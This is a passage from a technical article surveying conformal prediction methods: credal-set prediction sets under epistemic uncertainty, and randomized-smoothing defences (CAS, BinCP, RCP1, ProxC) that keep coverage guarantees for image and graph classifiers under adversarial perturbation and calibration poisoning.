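Real networks may not grow in either of these ways. New papers often concern new topics, for instance, and an operator would struggle to check whether all orders of arrival were equally likely. The authors suggest combining their method with existing techniques that give less weight to outdated calibration examples, though this weakens the guarantee. *Valid Conformal Prediction for Dynamic GNNs* (2024) instead proposes giving each node a separate representation for every point in time.

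### Sets built from several probability distributions

In the appendix to their paper, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski drew several random subgraphs around a test node, computed a prediction set on each, and included each label in the final set with a probability equal to the share of sets that contained it. They called the results Bernoulli prediction sets, after the term for a random yes-or-no draw. The idea became central to later work. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi et al., 2025) uses sets of this kind to handle uncertainty that comes from a model's limited knowledge. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski wrote it with colleagues including Alireza Javanmardi and Eyke Hüllermeier of LMU Munich and Willem Waegeman of Ghent University. The paper covers classification in general, with experiments on images and text.

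A model that gives two labels 50% each may have learned that such cases are evenly split, or its training data may have contained nothing similar. Statisticians call the randomness in the data aleatoric uncertainty and the lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. A single probability distribution cannot separate them, so the method starts from a credal set, which is a set of plausible distributions. One way to build this set is to train several networks and include their predictions and every weighted average of those predictions. The more the networks disagree, the larger the set is.

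The method then chooses a probability b<sub>k</sub> of including each label k. If π<sup>(1)</sup>, …, π<sup>(m)</sup> are the networks' predictions, it solves

minimise Σ<sub>k</sub> b<sub>k</sub> subject to Σ<sub>k</sub> b<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub><sup>(j)</sup> ≥ 1 − α for every j, with 0 ≤ b<sub>k</sub> ≤ 1

The sum of the b<sub>k</sub> is the expected set size, and each constraint requires coverage to meet the target if prediction j is correct. Both are linear, so a standard solver finds the optimum quickly. The weighted averages need no extra constraints because their coverage is an average of values that already meet the target.

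If α = 0.2 and a network predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for three labels, the solution with the smallest expected size always includes the first label and includes the second label half of the time. Its coverage is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8, and its expected size is 1.5. If another network predicts (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the same solution covers only 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 under that distribution. When it is not known which network is right, the optimum includes each of the first two labels with probability 0.889. This gives a coverage of exactly 0.8 under both predictions and increases the expected size by 0.28, to about 1.78.

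With only one distribution, the method reduces to APS. Shrinking the credal set never increases the expected size of the prediction set, whereas it can when APS is applied to the average of the networks' predictions. One drawback is that the draws are random and independent, so the prediction set in the example is empty about once in 81 cases, and repeated runs on the same input can give different prediction sets.

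If the credal set contains the true distribution, coverage is at least 1 − α for every input, not just on average. In practice, nobody can be sure that the credal set contains the true distribution. If it does for at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, at least that share has the desired coverage.

When nothing is known about the credal set, Javanmardi and colleagues use calibration to replace 1 − α in the constraints with a stricter or looser value λ, which is unrelated to the mixing weight in DAPS. They choose the smallest λ at which about a fraction 1 − β of the calibration examples reach coverage 1 − α. A new input then reaches that coverage with probability at least 1 − β. Calibration requires the true label probabilities of the calibration examples, which they estimate from many human annotators' answers. If each example has only one label, they can treat that label as certain, but the guarantee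 is then only approximate.

The researchers tested the method on photographs (CIFAR-10, ten labels), pairs of sentences that annotators often disagree about how to relate (ChaosNLI, three labels), and medical scans rated for quality (QualityMRI, two labels). Both 1 − α and 1 − β were 0.9. Each cell gives the share of inputs that reached 90% coverage, followed by the average set size.

| Dataset | No calibration | Calibrated on single labels | Calibrated on many annotators' answers |
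|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52%; 1.09 | 52%; 1.09 | 90%; 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI | 61%; 2.00 | 90%; 2.35 | 91%; 2.40 |
| QualityMRI | 33%; 1.36 | 77%; 1.81 | 94%; 1.93 |

Disagreement among the networks was a poor guide to their errors until the researchers calibrated it. Calibration on many annotators' answers reached the target coverage on every dataset, but on QualityMRI the prediction sets nearly always contained both labels, which made them of little use to a radiologist. QualityMRI has only 310 images, and the researchers used 10% of them for calibration.

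Another experiment on CIFAR-10 enlarged the credal sets until they contained the true distribution for 90% of images. The prediction sets then averaged 6.55 of the ten labels, and 97% of images reached the desired coverage. When the credal sets only had to contain the true distribution for 80% of images, the average fell to 1.72 labels, and 93% of images still reached the desired coverage. Prediction sets often cover well enough even when the credal set misses the true distribution, so requiring correct credal sets can make prediction sets larger than necessary.

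The credal sets added little after calibration. When the researchers averaged the networks' predictions and applied APS, calibrated in the same way, the resulting sets covered the true label equally often and were slightly smaller or the same size, for example 1.40 labels on CIFAR-10. The credal sets helped somewhat more on images with added noise, which the calibration data no longer represented. At the highest noise level, the uncalibrated method covered the true label 48% of the time and uncalibrated APS 36%. Calibration on clean images raised these figures to 67% and 64%, both still far below the intended 90%.

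## Prediction sets that hold under adversarial input

Conformal prediction loses its coverage guarantee when an attacker can alter a test photograph to push the true label's score below the threshold q. The calibration scores don't change, so the altered photograph's score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them.

An attacker's changes to an image can be invisible. Researchers usually limit their size r, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, with those values scaled from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an attacker with r = 0.25 can shift each one by about one brightness level out of 256. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, and coverage fell to almost zero at very small values of r.

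Robust conformal prediction aims for coverage of at least 1 − α on every altered input within r of the clean one. The defender sees only the received image and cannot tell whether anyone has altered it, but can allow for the worst case at either of two stages:

- At test time, the defender computes the highest score that each label could have on any image within r of the received one, and keeps the label if this score reaches q. The clean image is among those images, so the set contains every label that ordinary conformal prediction would have kept for it.
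- At calibration, the defender replaces each calibration score with the lowest value an attacker could have given it, and takes a lower threshold from the results. An altered test image scores at least as high as its own lowest value, which is exchangeable with the others.

### Bounding an average score

Both approaches need a limit on how far a score can move. A neural network's score can jump after a tiny change, so the first method and its successors at CISPA and Cologne use randomized smoothing, which runs the model on noisy copies of the input. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and some quantity between 0 and 1 averages p over the noisy copies of an image. For any image within distance r, the average is then at least

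Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

and at most the same expression with a plus sign. Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, Φ⁻¹(0.6) is 0.253, subtracting 0.5 gives −0.247, and Φ(−0.247) is about 0.40. The attacker cannot push the average below 0.40, whatever the model. Stronger noise tightens the bound but makes images harder to classify, so the prediction sets start larger and grow more slowly with r.

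Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano introduced robust conformal prediction of this kind in 2021. They used the average noisy score as the conformity score and adjusted it at test time. Zargarbashi and colleagues identified four weaknesses in the method. It uses only the mean of the noisy scores, protects test inputs but not calibration data, and handles only continuous data. It also ignores the error from estimating the mean with a limited number of noisy copies. Yan, Romano and Weng later found that correcting for this error made the prediction sets include every label, and they had to change the score to make the sets smaller.

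### Using the whole distribution of scores

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski presented the replacement, called CDF-aware sets (CAS), at the ICML conference in 2024. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives the share of noisy scores at or below each value.

This extra information matters because two images can have the same average score of 0.6 with different distributions of scores. For one image, 60% of the noisy copies might score 1 and the rest 0, while for the other, all the copies score between 0.55 and 0.65. A bound based on the mean has to allow for the first case, so it gives 0.40 for both images. But altering an image only changes how likely each noisy copy is, so if no copy of the second image can score below 0.55, neither can its average.

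CAS divides the range of scores at the points b<sub>1</sub> < … < b<sub>m</sub> and records the share p<sub>j</sub> of noisy scores at or below each point. Applying the Gaussian bound to every share gives an upper limit on the average score:

b<sub>m</sub> − Σ<sub>j=2</sub><sup>m−1</sup> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p<sub>j</sub>) − r/σ) (b<sub>j+1</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)

Calibration uses a matching lower limit. For binary data such as node attributes, the paper extends the sparse smoothing that Bojchevski had developed in Munich. CAS gave smaller sets than the 2021 method on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the citation network Cora-ML, and the difference grew with r.

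The paper recommends making the adjustment at calibration, where each example needs one bound, for its true label, and the defender computes it only once. Adjusting at test time requires a bound for every label of every new input, or 1,000 bounds per image on ImageNet. With 204 calibration images and 100 test images from CIFAR-10, adjusting at calibration instead reduced the total time from 3.08 to 0.94 seconds. It also gave smaller sets after correction for sampling error.

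CAS was also the first method with a guarantee against poisoned calibration data. The attacker wants to raise the threshold q so that true labels drop out of the sets. The defender assumes that at most k examples were altered and searches for the lowest threshold that any permitted clean version of the data could have produced. The real clean data are one of those versions, so the result is never higher than the clean threshold. A standard solver can do this search, a mixed-integer linear program, in a few minutes.

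A few false labels are enough to do noticeable damage. On CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 150 calibration images, two flipped labels reduced ordinary coverage from 89.7% to 85.9%. The robust threshold restored it to 90.1%, and the average set on clean data grew from 1.41 labels to 1.62. Protecting against altered images requires larger sets. If the attacker can alter every calibration image by r = 0.25, the sets average 7.32 of the ten labels after correction for sampling error, compared with 1.76 if the attacker can alter only three images. The same defence can protect against poisoning and evasion at the same time.

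The main cost of CAS is running the model on about 10,000 noisy copies of each input.

### One certificate for all inputs

In 2025, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski reduced this number to about 150 on CIFAR-10 with a method called binarized conformal prediction (BinCP). It turns each noisy score into a yes or a no, according to whether the score reaches a level τ. With p = 0.6, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, and leaving sampling error aside, it works as follows:

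1. For each calibration example, find the highest level that at least 60% of the true label's noisy scores reach.
2. Treat these levels as ordinary conformity scores and compute their conformal threshold, τ.
3. Apply the Gaussian bound once to 0.6, which gives 0.40.
4. For a test input, keep every label for which at least 40% of the noisy scores reach τ.

Conformal prediction guarantees that, with probability 1 − α, at least 60% of the true label's noisy scores on the clean input reach τ. The attacker cannot push this share below 40%, so the label stays in the set. The bound depends only on p, r and σ, so the same 40% applies to every image and label, whereas CAS needs a separate bound for each calibration example. For these yes-or-no scores, adjusting for the attack at calibration provably produces the same sets as adjusting at test time under the common kinds of noise.

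Tighter bounds on sampling error reduce the number of noisy copies needed. These bounds must hold for all calibration examples and labels at once, so each estimate gets only a tiny share of the permitted error. For yes-or-no counts, the Clopper-Pearson interval, an exact method from 1934, gives narrower margins than the general inequalities CAS relies on.

The difference is largest on ImageNet. With 2,000 noisy copies per image and a 90% coverage target, CAS returned all 1,000 labels. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski therefore compared the methods at 85%, where BinCP gave smaller sets. Without the correction for sampling error, the two methods gave sets of similar size, so BinCP's advantage on ImageNet comes mostly from how it handles that error. BinCP also accepts scores without upper or lower limits. If the attacker's budget limits the sum of absolute changes, a different kind of noise lets the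 defender compute the shares exactly, without a correction.

### One noisy pass

Even 150 passes per input are too many for a large model. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. Their method, RCP1, adds noise once to each calibration input and once to the test input, then runs ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter coverage target. It bounds the coverage probability itself, so it never has to estimate an average score. The proof has three steps:

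1. Every input receives independent noise from the same distribution, so the noisy examples are still exchangeable. Ordinary conformal prediction with target 1 − α′ therefore covers a clean test input with at least that probability.
2. For a given test example and threshold, the true label has some probability β of being kept, depending on the test noise. Being kept is a yes-or-no event, so an attack can lower β to no less than c(β) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).
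3. β differs between examples, and only its average is known. The function c is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so the average of c(β) is at least c of the average. Coverage under attack is therefore at least c(1 − α′).

For example, suppose r/σ = 0.5 and β is 1 for half of the images and 0.926 for the other half, so that β averages 0.963. Under attack, coverage stays at 1 for the first half and at least 0.828 for the second. Average coverage is therefore at least 0.914, which is more than c(0.963), about 0.90.

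The defender finds the stricter target by inverting the bound: 1 − α′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ). For 90% robust coverage at r/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, adding 0.5 gives 1.78, and the target is Φ(1.78), or about 96.3%. The drawback is that clean images get more coverage than the user asked for, which makes their prediction sets larger.

The table compares average set sizes on CIFAR-10 for the same type of network, with σ = 0.5 and a 90% target. The CAS and BinCP results come from the BinCP paper, and the RCP1 results come from the RCP1 paper.

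| r | CAS, 2,000 copies | BinCP, 2,000 copies | RCP1, one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.95 | 2.56 | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 2.84 | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 4.22 | 3.52 | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 5.71 | 4.29 | 10.00 |

RCP1 fails at r = 0.75 because it would have to calibrate at about 99.7%. That takes roughly 370 calibration images, but the experiment had about 205. At r = 0.25, BinCP needed between 150 and 200 copies to give smaller sets than RCP1.

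On ImageNet, RCP1's sets were about as large as those of BinCP with 64 to 128 copies. In a pipeline that removes noise with a diffusion model and then classifies the image with a vision transformer, RCP1 would take an estimated 2 minutes 46 seconds to process 5,000 images, compared with an estimated 5 hours 55 minutes for BinCP with 128 copies. The sets can still be too large to use. With a smaller network and r = 0.25, they averaged 34 of the 1,000 labels, and only 43% had ten labels or fewer.

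The same argument works for conformal risk control, which limits an average loss instead of the chance of missing the true label. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested this on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The model marks the area where pedestrians or cars might be, and the loss is the share of their pixels that it leaves unmarked. To keep this loss below 15% under attacks of r = 0.06 with σ = 0.25, the defender calibrates for about 10%. The area marked for pedestrians grew from 18.9% to 25.2% of the image, although pedestrians filled only 1.6%. These results come from a single run with 100 calibration images.

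RCP1 gives a weaker kind of guarantee than CAS or BinCP. Setting sampling error aside, those methods ensure that if the clean image's set contains the true label, the altered image's set does too. RCP1 ensures only that the sets for altered images contain the true label often enough on average over fresh noise. If an operator fixed the noise to get reproducible results, an attacker who knew it could compute exactly what the model would receive and break the guarantee. With fresh noise, however, the same image can get a small set on one run and a large one on the next, and this variation is considerably greater than with BinCP at 150 copies.

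### Cheaper certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, apply the reasoning behind RCP1 to ordinary robustness certificates. Certifying one image by randomized smoothing takes about 2,000 passes through the model. Their method, ProxC, replaces the certificate with a quick check that approves a prediction if the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold λ. Some approvals will be wrong, but calibration limits how often the check approves a prediction that an attack has changed.

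Calibration requires a few hundred unlabeled images, and the defender runs the full certificate once on each. Only images that fail the certificate can lead to wrong approvals, so the defender picks the lowest λ at which the quick check rarely approves noisy copies of them. To keep wrong approvals below 5% at r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the quick check can approve only about 2.7% of these copies.

With these settings on ImageNet, the full certificate approved 70.1% of images and the quick check 56.1%. Wrong approvals stayed at 2.3%. The quick check takes one pass, but the prediction still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 passes to 51. An operator can recover the lost approvals by running the full certificate on images the quick check doesn't approve, but the whole process is then only 2.4 times faster than full certification.

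ProxC also shows how loose the averaging step in RCP1's proof can be. In a version that takes more computation to calibrate, the defender estimates the worst case for each calibration image separately, then averages. With a vision transformer at r = 0.5, using 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image raised the share of approved images from 37.5% to 49.8%, compared with 68.4% for the full certificate. At r = 0.75, single-copy calibration gave no usable result, while the version with more copies approved 38.9%. The defender does the extra computation only once, during calibration, and the check still takes one pass per test image.

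### Methods without noise

Other researchers avoid noise. Jeary, Kuipers, Hosseini and Paoletti (2024) use neural network verifiers, programs that compute limits on a network's output over all permitted inputs. Massena and colleagues, in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025), use networks whose output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Both methods take one pass per input, and neither depends on a random noise draw. However, verifiers need access to the model's weights and work efficiently only for some types of network, while the smoothing methods need only the model's outputs.

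The group's comparisons favour smoothing. On CIFAR-10 at r = 0.02, Jeary and colleagues reported sets averaging about 4.45 labels, and Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtained sets less than half that size. RCP1 also gave smaller sets than both rivals at small r. However, the group took the rivals' figures from the rivals' papers and compared them with results from different models, in RCP1's case a large pretrained vision transformer. The comparisons show that smoothing can use a stronger model, but they do not isolate the effect of the conformal method.

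*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) raises a more basic objection to existing robust methods, apparently including BinCP. These methods take the input to the score as given and limit how far an attacker can shift the result, so their guarantees are probabilistic or leave a gap. The paper instead proposes computing the score from a representation that the attacker's permitted changes do not affect, which keeps coverage exact. This suits network traffic, where an attacker cannot control some features, better than photographs, where an attacker can change every pixel.

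### Graphs under attack

CAS and BinCP have results for Cora-ML only in the transductive setting. Memorising the clean graph is enough for robustness there, so Zargarbashi and Bojchevski use the results only to compare the two methods. In the inductive setting, the group handles naturally growing graphs by recomputing the threshold, but under attack this would mean calibrating on scores that the attacker has influenced. EvA's attack on coverage exploits this weakness, and the BinCP paper leaves a defence to future work. CAS was also not designed to stop attacks that aim to enlarge the prediction sets.
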